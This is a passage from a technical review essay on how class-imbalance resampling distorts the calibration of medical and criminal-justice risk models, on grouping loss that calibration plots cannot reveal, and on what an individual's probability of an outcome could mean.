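Intharah and colleagues counted 34,416 works that cite the original 2002 paper on SMOTE, more than 5,000 of them published in 2025. In 47% of a random sample of applications, the model was meant to inform a decision about a person, such as a patient or a borrower. Only two of the 110 applications whose full text they obtained assessed calibration.

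The effect of balancing on the scores follows from simple arithmetic. Among 1,000 patients with a 2% base rate, 20 have the outcome and 980 do not. Undersampling keeps all 20 of the first group and 20 of the second, or one in 49. Because the discarding is random, it thins out the patients without the outcome by the same factor at every level of risk. For patients whose true risk is p, the odds in the balanced data are therefore

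49 × p/(1 − p).

For any base rate π, the factor is (1 − π)/π. Increasing the number of events 49-fold, or giving each a weight of 49, has the same effect on a model that fits the altered data well. The scores then look like this:

| True risk | Score after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 98% |

A doctor who reads these scores as risks and treats patients who score above 10% would treat anyone with a true risk above about 0.23%. The doctor would be accepting up to 441 needless treatments for each necessary one, when they meant to accept up to nine.

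Multiplying everyone's odds by 49 doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change the AUROC. Balancing the data and using a cut-off of 50% selects the same patients as leaving the data alone and using a cut-off of 2%. In this ideal case, lowering the threshold achieves everything that balancing does, without distorting the probabilities.

In the ideal case, the change is also easy to undo. Dividing the odds by 49, or subtracting ln 49 (about 3.89) from the log-odds, turns an estimate of 84% back into 10%.

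### Evidence from simulations and hospital data

According to Intharah and colleagues, van den Goorbergh and colleagues showed in 2022 that undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all made logistic regression models strongly overestimate risk. None of these methods raised the AUROC. They did improve the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but moving the decision threshold improved it just as much.

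Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the test to more flexible algorithms. They simulated 2,000 datasets for each of 18 combinations of base rate (50%, 20% or 2%), number of predictors and training sample size. For each dataset, they built 30 models by training six algorithms, two of which balance the data internally, on the original data and on four versions balanced by different methods.

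At a base rate of 20%, the four standard algorithms were well calibrated when they learned from unaltered data. With balancing, they overestimated risk, except for the random forest (an average over many decision trees) combined with oversampling. At 2%, no model was reliably calibrated. The curves from unaltered data varied widely between simulated datasets, but their calibration intercepts centred on zero, while balancing pushed the risk estimates upwards. For logistic regression, the median Brier score was 0.02 without balancing and between 0.15 and 0.19 with it. Giving everyone a risk of zero would also result in a Brier score of 0.02, so balancing made the model several times worse on this measure than one that rates the outcome as impossible.

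The same researchers then used the records of 34,098 intensive-care patients in Boston, about 17% of whom died within 90 days. Every model that involved balancing overestimated the risk of death, this time including the random forest with oversampling.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of medical problems, using ten datasets that covered 605,842 patients and outcomes with frequencies from 1.9% to 34.9%. Some researchers retrained their own published models on balanced data and changed nothing else. All the scores came from patients who were not in the training data, at the natural base rate. Balancing typically lowered the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, and raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080.

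Their results also provide a check on the odds formula. If a model is calibrated before balancing, its calibration intercept should change from about 0 to −ln[(1 − π)/π]. The table compares this prediction with the intercepts that Andersen and colleagues report for four of the models:

| Outcome and algorithm | Base rate | Predicted intercept | No balancing | Under-sampling | Over-sampling | SMOTE |
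|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

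The formula closely predicts the effect of undersampling in all four cases, and for logistic regression it works for every resampling method. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, sometimes show much less distortion after oversampling or SMOTE, probably because such flexible models can fit small regions around the duplicated or invented patients without inflating the odds for everyone else.

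One of the ten datasets, on cardiovascular death among people with prediabetes, doesn't offer a clean comparison. The intercept was −3.30 even for the model supposedly trained on unaltered data. That is close to what balancing would produce, so the original method may already have included some form of balancing. Leaving this dataset out would not weaken the general result, because its baseline model was already miscalibrated.

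### When the distortion is hard to undo

Undersampling reduces the number of people without the outcome in the data but doesn't change what they are like on average. SMOTE adds artificial cases between real ones, so it also changes what people with the outcome are like. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested whether the odds formula could still correct the scores. With boosted trees, the average ECE was 0.090 after SMOTE and 0.096 after applying the formula, while isotonic regression on held-out data reduced it to 0.026.

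Liu suspects that the invented cases are the cause. Another possible cause, suggested by the intercepts in the table above, is that boosted trees take on only part of the expected distortion, so a formula that removes all of it pushes the scores too low.

Undersampling has the different drawback of throwing most of the data away. The rarest outcome in Liu's study affected 34 of 2,417 cases (1.4%), so balancing left about 50 cases for training. The ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small sample, because another sample of the same size gave an ECE of 0.397. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the small sample from the effect of the false base rate. A model that learned nothing from 50 balanced cases would give everyone a score of about 50% and have an ECE of about 0.49, so the false base rate could account for the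 whole error.

Recalibrating on new data is more dependable than using the formula, but it requires a sample with the natural base rate and enough events. It may also need to correct more than the overall level of the estimates. Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration often failed to repair models built on balanced data, but they adjusted only the intercept, which left any error in the slope. Platt scaling also adjusts the slope, but Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, warn against using it automatically. Because it can correct only errors of a particular shape, they conclude that it may be suitable if it could have calibrated the same kind of model trained on all the data.

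Liu is more optimistic, because Platt scaling reduced the average ECE after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021, compared with 0.052 for models with neither balancing nor recalibration. However, Liu did not recalibrate the models trained without balancing, so the result shows that recalibration works, but not that balancing followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone.

### What can be said for resampling

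Resampling does help some algorithms. In a 2019 benchmark described by Intharah and colleagues, Kovács ran 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets with four fairly simple algorithms. SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.857 to 0.900 for a support vector machine, which separates the classes with a boundary, and from 0.812 to 0.881 for a single decision tree. These are gains in ranking, which a different threshold could not have produced. Carriero and colleagues also found that balancing improved ranking by support vector machines and random forests at a base rate of 2%. In a few situations, undersampling followed by recalibration gave these algorithms slightly better calibration than unaltered data did.

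The advantage of resampling mostly disappears with stronger algorithms. In tests by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE did better than no resampling in 83.5% of comparisons when the measure combined sensitivity and specificity at a fixed cut-off, but in only 49.7% when the measure was the AUROC. With random forests and boosted trees, choosing a better threshold without resampling beat SMOTE even on the combined measure. Andersen and colleagues found an exception in which undersampling raised the AUROC for low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91, but it worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

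Some of the most impressive results in favour of resampling may come from errors in testing. In *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023) predicted which of 7,570 urology patients would return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days; 10% did. A random forest's AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.96 after the researchers balanced the data with a method related to SMOTE, but its risk estimates became too high. They concluded that such a model could still be useful where doctors only need to tell low-risk patients from high-risk ones.

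But they seem to have calculated these figures by cross-validation within the resampled data. If so, an invented patient could be in the test portion while the real patients it was generated from were in the training portion, which would make the test too easy. The results fit this explanation, since undersampling, which adds no invented patients, raised the random forest's AUROC only to 0.83. Intharah and colleagues report that more than 20 studies of preterm birth had near-perfect results that collapsed once other researchers separated the test data before oversampling. They estimate that this mistake occurs in 37% of applications.

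Resampling is therefore defensible when an algorithm ranks people better with it on properly separated test data, and when the developers recalibrate the scores or use them only for ranking. It is a poor default for a model used to tell patients their risk. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, recommends that authors who correct class imbalance explain why and how, and describe any recalibration afterwards.

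### Suicide models and a language model

Few developers of suicide models have taken that precaution. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers corrected for class imbalance in 41 of the 167 models, but recalibrated only one of those 41 to the original base rate. In one case the developers gave people who died by suicide a weight of 124/125 and everyone else a weight of 1/125. This multiplies the odds by 124, so a patient with a true risk of 1 in 125, or 0.8%, should get a score of about 50%.

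Most developers would not have noticed such an error, because they assessed calibration for only 15 of the 167 models. They reported the AUROC for 147, with a respectable median of 0.82. The reviewers still identify five models, including OxMIS, that both ranked patients well and had adequate calibration in new data. But England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against using prediction models for people who have harmed themselves.

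Risk estimates can be just as inflated when nobody has balanced the data. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to estimate each hospital patient's probability of dying during their stay. The model received the patient's record but no examples of patients with known outcomes. It ranked the patients very well, with an AUROC of 0.926, but its average estimate was 31.2%, while only 2.6% of the patients died. The ECE was 0.286, which is the gap between the average estimate and the death rate. The records helped the model distinguish sicker patients from healthier ones, but it had no information about how common death was in this hospital.

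Recalibration with two parameters reduced the ECE to 0.007 and left the AUROC unchanged. The researchers also report that 50 patients with known outcomes were enough to bring the ECE down to about 0.03, but telling every patient that the risk of death was zero would have given a similar ECE of 0.026. A sample of 50 patients would include only about one death on average, which is very little information for estimating a base rate.

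### "High risk" of violence

A court may see only a label such as "high risk", without a probability. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) examines how often such a label can be correct when the outcome is rearrest for a violent felony before trial. In most US jurisdictions, this happens to between 2% and 5% of released defendants.

The answer depends on the base rate and on the tool's likelihood ratio:

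LR = (share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags) / (share of people without the outcome whom it flags).

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a flagged person has the outcome equal the base-rate odds multiplied by this ratio:

odds after a flag = LR × π/(1 − π).

For the flag to be right at least half the time, these odds must be at least 1, so the likelihood ratio must be at least (1 − π)/π. Balancing inflates the odds by the same factor, which is 49 at a base rate of 2%.

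Pollanen estimated the likelihood ratio of COMPAS from the records of 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Of those who went on to violent reoffending, COMPAS had flagged 39.6% as high risk. It had also flagged 9.2% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Violent reoffending was unusually common in these data, at 17.3%, partly because the definition was broad. The table shows what the same ratio would mean at lower base rates:

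| Base rate | LR needed for half of flags to be right | Flags that are right if LR = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3% (Broward County) | 4.8 | 47% |
| 5% | 19 | 18% |
| 3% | 32 | 12% |
| 2% | 49 | 8% |

The last three rows assume that COMPAS would separate people equally well for a narrower, rarer outcome, which Pollanen did not test. Other evidence makes a much higher likelihood ratio unlikely. A review of 19 tools found a median AUROC of 0.68 for violent reoffending, and tools with an AUROC of about that size generally have likelihood ratios below 5 at the cut-offs in use.

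Recalibration cannot close this gap, because it keeps people in the same order. If a court flags the 100 defendants with the highest scores and 12 of them are later rearrested for violence, recalibrating the scores would leave the same 100 flagged, including the same 12. Recalibration does change who is labeled "high risk" if the label means a score above a fixed probability. A calibrated tool that flagged only people with a risk of at least 50% would be right about most of them. But a weak tool would give hardly anyone such a score, so it would miss most of the people who go on to commit violence.

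The strongest objection, in Pollanen's view, is that rearrest rates come only from defendants whom judges released, and the defendants they detained may have been more dangerous. If so, the base rate among all defendants is higher than the recorded rate, and the required likelihood ratio is lower. Pollanen replies that even doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% would leave the required ratio at about 16, several times what current tools seem to achieve. Undetected violence would also raise the true rate, but it would have to be very common to bring the required ratio down to 4 or 5.

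Poor records can lower the limit further for some defendants. Many tools count prior arrests and similar entries, and people in heavily policed neighbourhoods collect more of these even if they never become violent. Pollanen constructed an example with two groups that have the same 3% base rate. The tool flags the same share of the people who will become violent in each group, but it wrongly flags 1.1% of the others in the lightly policed group and 14.8% in the heavily policed one. As a result, 64% of flags are right in the first group and 11% in the second. These percentages depend on invented inputs, but the example shows that poor records can make a tool less accurate even when the statistical model has no errors.

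A low probability can still be correct. If the base rate is 3%, people with a calibrated score of 12% are about four times as likely to be rearrested for violence as the average defendant. It would be false to say that they will probably be violent, but a judge could easily take "high risk" to mean that. Pollanen suggests that reports should state how often the label is right, which would be about one time in nine for a typical tool at a 3% base rate.

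A low probability may justify acting, as a 10% risk of malignancy can justify advanced surgery. Detaining everyone with a 12% risk of violent rearrest would hold about seven people who would not have been rearrested for each one who would. Whether that is acceptable depends on how a court weighs a violent crime against months in jail for someone who would have done no harm. Pollanen uses 50% as a familiar benchmark, "more likely than not", and does not claim the law requires it.

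## How a calibrated score can be wrong for the people who receive it

A score can be perfectly calibrated at the moderate level and still not match the risk of anyone who receives it. This happens when a model gives the same score to people whose risks differ, and the overestimates for some cancel out the underestimates for others.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 women with an ovarian mass a score of 20%, and 200 of them have a malignancy. The score is calibrated. But a further test, which the model does not use, would divide the women into two halves:

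| Result of further test | Women | Malignancies | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Positive | 500 | 175 | 35% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The score is 15 percentage points too high for the first half and 15 points too low for the second.

A surgeon who follows the 10% rule and knows only the score would recommend advanced surgery to all 1,000 women. Among those with a negative test result, the surgeon would perform 475 needless operations to treat 25 malignancies. That is 19 for each malignancy, and the rule allows at most nine. If the surgeon knew the test results and operated only on the half with a positive result, 25 women with a malignancy would miss out on advanced surgery. By the surgeon's own weights, that is as bad as 225 needless operations, but this policy avoids 475, so its net benefit is equivalent to avoiding 250.

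The harm depends on the threshold. At 40%, nobody would get advanced surgery, with or without the test. At 30%, a surgeon who knew only the score would withhold the surgery from everyone, including 500 women with a risk of 35%.

### What a calcium scan adds to a heart risk score

Cardiology has a real test of this kind, a scan that measures calcium in the arteries of the heart. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* uses data from MESA, a long-running American study of heart disease. It sorts participants by PREVENT, a calculator of cardiovascular risk, and then by their calcium score. These are the shares who had a cardiovascular event within ten years:

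| Calcium score | "Low risk" on PREVENT | "Borderline risk" on PREVENT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 1 to 99 | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| 100 or more | 7.0% | 8.4% |

The borderline group as a whole had an event rate of about 3.8%, which was higher than the rate among people with no calcium and less than half the rate among those with the most. Each category covers a range of scores, so some of the variation may come from differences already reflected in the PREVENT scores. Those differences are unlikely to explain why low-risk people with a lot of calcium had more events than borderline people with none.

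The scan can also change who should take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. *Evolution of Coronary Calcium Screening for Assessment of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* describes an earlier analysis of MESA by Nasir and colleagues, from when the threshold for treatment was a ten-year risk of 7.5%. Of the people eligible for statins, 44% had a calcium score of zero, and their event rate was only about 4% over ten years. Part of the gap between 4% and 7.5% could be miscalibration, if the older calculator's scores were too high for everyone. But people over the threshold with a calcium score of 100 or more had event rates at or above 7.5%.

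### Three sources of squared error

The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, can be split into parts that separate the two problems. The split uses three probabilities for each person:

- S, the score.
- C, the share of people with the same score who have the outcome, or P(Y = 1 | S).
- Q, the share of people with the same measured features who have the outcome, or P(Y = 1 | X). Here X includes everything measured about the person, such as the further test, even if the model ignores some of it.

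The difference between score and outcome can be written as

S − Y = (S − C) + (C − Q) + (Q − Y).

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three products of different brackets. All the products average out to zero. Among people with the same features, S, C and Q are fixed and the average of Y is Q, so any product that contains (Q − Y) averages zero. Among people with the same score, S and C are fixed and the average of Q is C, so (S − C) × (C − Q) also averages zero. Only the squares are left. Among people with the same features, the average of (Q − Y)² is Q × (1 − Q)² + (1 − Q) × Q², which simplifies to Q × (1 − Q). Therefore

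average of (S − Y)² = average of (S − C)² + average of (C − Q)² + average of Q × (1 − Q).

The first term is the calibration loss. The second is the grouping loss, which equals the variance of Q among people with the same score, averaged over all scores. The third is the irreducible uncertainty, the error that would remain if everyone's score were Q. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove a general version that also covers log loss.

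In the example, C is 0.20 for everyone and Q is 0.05 or 0.35. The table compares three ways of scoring the same 1,000 women:

| Score given | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to everyone | 0.0100 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 | 0.1700 |
| 20% to everyone | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 | 0.1600 |
| 5% or 35%, depending on the test | 0 | 0 | 0.1375 | 0.1375 |

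Using the test lowers the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1375. The difference of 0.0225 is the variance of risk among women with a score of 20%, since each woman's risk is 0.15 from the average and 0.15² is 0.0225.

A Brier score alone does not show how much of the error a better model could remove. After recalibration, ADNEX had a Brier score of 0.118. Most of that could be irreducible, or much of it could be grouping loss.

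### Why a calibration plot cannot show grouping loss

A calibration plot shows C against S, but not Q. Consider three groups of 1,000 women who all score 20%. In the first, every woman's risk is 20%. In the second, half have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 35%. In the third, 200 women are certain to have a malignancy and 800 are certain not to. The grouping loss is 0 in the first group, 0.0225 in the second and 0.16 in the third, but all three produce the same point on the diagonal. The ECE, the AUROC and the Brier score also cannot distinguish the groups, because they depend only on scores and outcomes.

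Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, quote several publications, including a well-known textbook, that describe calibrated scores as if they were each person's true probability. They also show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee correct individual scores. If a program predicts malignancy only when the score passes 50%, giving every woman 20% leads to the same predictions as giving each her true probability of 5% or 35%. The program is therefore as accurate as the available features allow, even though every score is off by 15 percentage points.

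### Why recalibration cannot remove it

Recalibration turns each old score into a new one, so two women with the same old score get the same new score even if their risks differ. In the table above, recalibration can lower everyone's score from 30% to 20%, but it cannot separate out the women who should get 5%.

Recalibration can increase grouping loss by merging people whose scores used to differ. If isotonic regression combined two bands of equal size with true rates of 30% and 26%, and gave everyone in them a score of 28%, it would add 0.02², or 0.0004, to the grouping loss within those bands. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that recalibration can never reduce grouping loss, and that it leaves the loss unchanged if it keeps different scores different or if the new scores are exactly the observed frequencies.

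Charpentier and Fernandes Machado ran a simulation in which they knew every true probability. Recalibration brought the calibration loss close to zero but hardly affected the grouping loss. Adding a second predictor reduced the grouping loss substantially, and rounding the scores to a few values increased it. RisCanvi's cut-offs, which turn a score into low, medium or high risk, have a similar effect because a reader who sees only the level can't tell prisoners near the top of a band from those near the bottom.

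### Estimating grouping loss

Researchers can't calculate the grouping loss directly because they don't know Q. But they can look for groups of people who have similar scores and different outcome rates. The variance in outcome rates between those groups is a lower bound on the grouping loss, because any variation in Q within the groups would add to it.

Suppose a cheap marker is available instead of the further test. It correctly identifies three quarters of the women with a 5% risk and three quarters of those with a 35% risk. Malignancy rates would then be 12.5% among women with a low marker and 27.5% among those with a high one. Each rate is 7.5 percentage points from the average, which gives a lower bound on the grouping loss of 0.075², or about 0.0056. This bound shows that the women's risks differ, but it is only a quarter of the actual grouping loss.

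The method in *Beyond calibration* automates this search:

1. Sort people into bins by score, typically 15.
2. In each bin, use half of the data to build a decision tree, which looks for features that separate people with the outcome from people without it.
3. Measure the outcome rate in each branch on the other half of the data, so that patterns the tree found by chance do not count.
4. Calculate the variance between branches and correct it for two biases.

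One bias comes from the small number of women in each branch. If all 1,000 women had a risk of 20% and the tree sorted them into 50 branches of 20, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.008, a third of the true grouping loss in the 5% and 35% example. The other bias comes from the bins, since people in the same bin have slightly different scores and so may have different risks. For a calibrated model with ten bins of equal width, this can add as much as 0.0025.

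Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers, treating a correct classification as the outcome and the model's confidence as the score. The test images were paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. For one classifier, ConvNeXt Tiny, recalibration cut the calibration loss from 0.017 to almost nothing, but the estimated lower bound on its grouping loss went from 0.036 to 0.039. A grouping loss of 0.039 means the typical gap between a calibrated score and the actual rate is about 20 percentage points.

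On ordinary images like those in the training data, the researchers found little or no grouping loss. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern, with an estimated grouping loss of 0.000 for topics from its training and 0.015 for new ones. If clinical models behave similarly, a hospital that adopts a model built elsewhere should check for grouping loss as well as recalibrating. But none of these tests involved patients, and an estimate near zero does not prove that grouping loss is absent, because the tree may have missed the features that matter.

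### How much worse the decisions become

A large grouping loss does not always lead to bad decisions. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) worked out how the two kinds of loss affect decisions at a given threshold. They measure regret, the expected benefit lost by using the score instead of Q. They prove that anyone who has only the score does best to recalibrate it and apply the usual threshold t. The total regret is the sum of a calibration regret, which recalibration removes, and a grouping regret, which remains.

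The calibration regret has an exact formula. With B and H as the benefit and harm that set the threshold, it is

(B + H) × |C − t|

for each person whose S and C are on opposite sides of the threshold, and zero for everyone else. This explains why recalibrating ADNEX barely changed the value of decisions at 10%. It moved about 118 women across the threshold, but about 11% of them had a malignancy, so C was only one point away from t.

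No formula can give the grouping regret from the grouping loss alone, because the regret depends on how many people's risks are on the other side of the threshold. But it must lie between two bounds. If G is the variance of risk among people with a given score, the bounds for those people are:

- at least (B + H) × (G − V), or zero if that is negative, where V is (1 − C) × (C − t) when C is at or above the threshold and C × (t − C) when it is below
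- at most ½ × (B + H) × (√(G + (C − t)²) − |C − t|).

For the women with a score of 20% and a threshold of 10%, the lower bound on regret is zero and the upper bound is 0.040 × (B + H). The actual regret is 0.025 × (B + H). Since B is nine times H at this threshold, the actual regret equals 0.25 × H per woman, which matches the 250 needless operations per 1,000 women found earlier.

The lower bound is zero because a different mix of risks could have the same variance and do no harm. If about 69% of the women had a risk of 10% and 31% had a risk of 42.5%, the average would still be 20% and the grouping loss 0.0225, but nobody would be below the threshold, so operating on everyone would be right. Grouping loss matters most when the score is close to the threshold. With a threshold of 20%, some regret would be unavoidable, and in the 5% and 35% example it would equal the upper bound, 0.075 ×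 (B + H).

The researchers tested these results on six language models that detect hate speech, using 14 datasets and 11 thresholds between 1% and 99%. They tried nine ways of improving the models after training. Five only recalibrated the scores, and the other four also used the text. Of those four, one retrained the model's last layer, two trained a new model on both the text and the old score, and one corrected the scores separately in each branch of a decision tree.

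The estimated calibration regret explained 88% of the variation in the benefit of standard recalibration. The ECE and similar measures predicted this benefit very poorly, since a badly calibrated score can still be on the right side of the threshold. More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression. The estimated grouping regret, taken as the midpoint of the two bounds, explained about half of the variation in the other four methods' gains beyond recalibration. Calibration errors, the Brier score and the AUROC each explained 10% or less.

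These results support the warning by Van Calster and colleagues that good discrimination and calibration do not show that a model is fit to guide decisions about ovarian surgery. They also suggest when a model is worth improving. If the regret is mostly calibration regret, recalibration is easy and sufficient. If it is mostly grouping regret, the model has to make better use of its features. If both are small but the decisions are still not good enough, Perez-Lebel and colleagues recommend collecting more informative features.

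Reducing grouping loss may not change any decision. Correcting the 20% scores with the cheap marker would give women scores of 12.5% or 27.5%, which are both closer to the truth on average. But both are above 10%, so the surgeon would still operate on everyone.

### Wrong compared with what?

In the example, a score of 20% correctly states how common malignancy is among women with that score, but it is wrong compared with what the further test would show. Likewise, the 55-year-old woman's ADNEX scores of 67.6% with her CA-125 result and 80.8% without it could both be calibrated, because they average over different groups of women.

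The 5% and 35% groups could be split again. Suppose a second test shows that 450 of the 500 women in the 5% group have a risk of 1%, while the other 50 have a risk of 41%. The group's average is still 5%. A surgeon who relied on the first test would have advised those 50 women against advanced surgery, although their risk is four times the threshold. For them, the original score of 20% would have led to the better decision.

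The second test would also reduce the so-called irreducible uncertainty from 0.1375 to 0.1303. This uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of features, because any new feature that helps predict the outcome turns part of it into grouping loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado account for this by adding a fourth term to the decomposition for differences in risk that the measured features do not capture. The mathematics does not establish whether adding features would ever lead to a true risk for each individual.

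We need evidence about a group to show that a score is wrong in this sense, such as a malignancy rate of 5% among women who were told their risk was 20%. A surprising result in one patient is not enough, since about 25 of every 500 women who correctly receive a score of 5% will have a malignancy.

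## What the probability for one individual could mean

Suppose a doctor tells a 58-year-old man that his risk of a heart attack in the next ten years is 12%. If the number comes from a calibrated model, about 12% of the people who receive it will have a heart attack in that time. To also be correct for him individually, the number would have to match something other than his outcome, because he will either have a heart attack or not.

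*On Individual Risk*, by the statistician Philip Dawid (2018), reviews theories of what a probability for one individual could mean. Some treat probability as a feature of groups, and others as a feature of single cases.

### A frequency in a group

On the simplest reading, "your risk is 12%" means that 12% of some group the man belongs to have a heart attack within ten years. Researchers can check this by counting. For repeatable processes such as coin tosses, some statisticians prefer to define probability as the proportion that an endless series of tosses would approach. Nobody can observe an endless series, so researchers can only estimate that proportion from data.

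One of Dawid's examples is the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 about choosing to have a preventive double mastectomy. She said her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, "although the risk is different in the case of each woman". The figure seems to come from the website of Myriad Genetics, a testing company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. It was a frequency among carriers, and the top of a range, but she presented it as her own risk.

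Another example is a brain-imaging study of released offenders by Aharoni and colleagues. The offenders did a task that required them to respond to some signals and hold back on others. Those with low activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, had a 52% chance of rearrest within four years, compared with 31% for those with high activity. Dawid asks what these figures mean for a newly released man with low activity.

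Part of the problem is statistical. When Poldrack and colleagues reanalysed the data, adding brain activity to the model improved its predictive accuracy by less than 3%. Aharoni and colleagues also reanalysed the data and found that their original figures were too optimistic, though by a smaller amount. A larger study could settle that dispute. But even if exactly 52% of offenders with low activity were rearrested, that figure would be an average over people, many of whom would differ from the new man in age, criminal record or job prospects.

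A wider margin of error doesn't settle what a probability means for one individual. Hart, Michie and Cooke, who study violence risk assessment, described a card game in which the player wins unless the card is a diamond. Over 10,000 deals, the player can expect to win between 74% and 76% of the time. They applied the formula for that range to a single deal and got 12% to 99%. Dawid considers this a misuse because the success rate on one deal can only be 0% or 100%, and the 75% chance of winning already expresses the uncertainty about which it will be.

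### A degree of belief

The 12% could instead describe the doctor's state of mind. On this view, it means that she would pay up to £12 for a ticket worth £100 if the man has a heart attack. The statement is true if she would accept that bet. Whether he has a heart attack can't show that she was wrong about her own belief, and another doctor with different information could honestly give a different number.

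In *Epidemiologic Evidence*, the philosopher Jonathan Fuller recommends a version of this view for medicine. He compares a study in which 3% of people had a heart attack to an urn in which three of a hundred balls are orange. Someone who has drawn a ball without looking at it should be 3% confident that it is orange, although its colour is already fixed. Likewise, a doctor who knows only the study result should be 3% confident that her patient will have a heart attack.

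Fuller's proposal concerns the belief a doctor ought to have, which must be more than consistent. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, points out that a person could consistently be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as they were 1% sure that it won't. A useful degree of belief has to respond to evidence, so the doctor still needs to know which evidence should determine her estimate.

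### A physical chance

Doctors also tell patients that a statin will lower their risk from 3% to 2%. They seem to be describing a change in the patient's body, since the drug doesn't work by changing the doctor's beliefs. Fuller concludes that medicine usually treats risk as a propensity, a physical tendency of the individual case to produce an outcome. Dawid compares this to the propensity of a lump of arsenic to kill anyone who eats it.

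If propensities exist, "your risk is 12%" is true when the man's body and circumstances have a tendency of that strength, regardless of what anyone believes or what happens to other people. This is the most literal sense in which an estimate could be correct for an individual, but it is very hard to check. An engineer could examine a hundred-sided die, find three orange faces and conclude that it has a 3% propensity to land on orange, but a cardiologist can't inspect a patient in a comparable way. Fuller argues that studies don't measure propensities directly, and that an average of 3% could hide large differences between patients. It is also unclear whether heart attacks involve chance in this sense, since they result from fatty deposits that rupture and clots that block an artery.

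Dawid finds that philosophers offer little help with measuring the probability for one individual. David Lewis proposed that someone who knows only that an event has a 60% chance should be 60% confident that it will happen. We can apply this principle once we know the chance, but we can't use it to find the chance. For Lewis, the chance of an event at a given time also depends on the complete history of the world up to that time, and a patient's file doesn't contain that history.

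### The support that evidence gives

Logical probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a conclusion. The man's risk is 12% in this sense if the evidence supports the prediction of a heart attack to that degree. Two doctors with the same evidence should therefore reach the same number, even if their hunches differ. But Dawid sees no routine and unambiguous way to calculate that number. Counting heart attacks would add to the evidence without showing how strongly the original evidence supported the prediction. The man would also have a different logical probability for each body of evidence about him, so a blood test could change his risk from 12% to 20% without making the first number wrong.

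### From group frequencies to individuals

Since frequencies are the easiest of these to observe, Dawid asks when a group's frequency can serve as the probability for one of its members. Someone who defines probability as a long-run frequency must assume that the members are identical in every relevant way, which is plausible for tosses of one coin but not for patients or prisoners.

Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief needs only a weaker condition, exchangeability. A teacher's beliefs about exam results are exchangeable if shuffling the students' names would not change the probabilities she assigns. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that anyone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless sequence must be certain that the frequency will settle at some value. If they learn that value, they should use it as the probability for each member. The students can differ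 greatly in ability, provided the teacher doesn't know which ones are strong.

The condition fails as soon as she learns that one student, Karl, is unusually bright. Even before that, more than one frequency could serve as his risk of failing Statistics:

- the share of his other exams that he fails
- the share of other students who fail Statistics
- the share of attempts he would fail if he could retake Statistics indefinitely.

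Each would be the right probability for someone who knew only that frequency, but they will usually differ.

The frequency over endless retakes may not be a fixed fact about Karl, although it looks like the most personal of the three. Suppose every pass makes him more confident and every failure makes him less confident. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red ball, representing a pass, and one green ball, representing a failure. After each draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. The share of red draws eventually settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending largely on the early draws. Before the first draw, the sensible probability of a pass is 1/2, whatever the long-run share turns out to be.

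Dawid suggests that criminal careers may be similar, because committing an offence can make further offences more likely. If so, a prisoner's eventual rate of offending depends partly on what happens after release, and is not simply a tendency he already had when he left prison.

### A patient who belongs to several groups

Using a group's frequency as one person's probability also requires choosing the group, which is called the reference class. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the frequencies in those groups can be very different. John Venn discussed this difficulty in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach named it "the problem of the reference class" in 1949.

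Devanesan describes a patient from a population with a 3% risk of heart attack who may also have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete. With invented numbers, the records for a woman who is both diabetic and an athlete might look like this:

| Group | Women | Heart attacks in ten years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women of her age | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3% |
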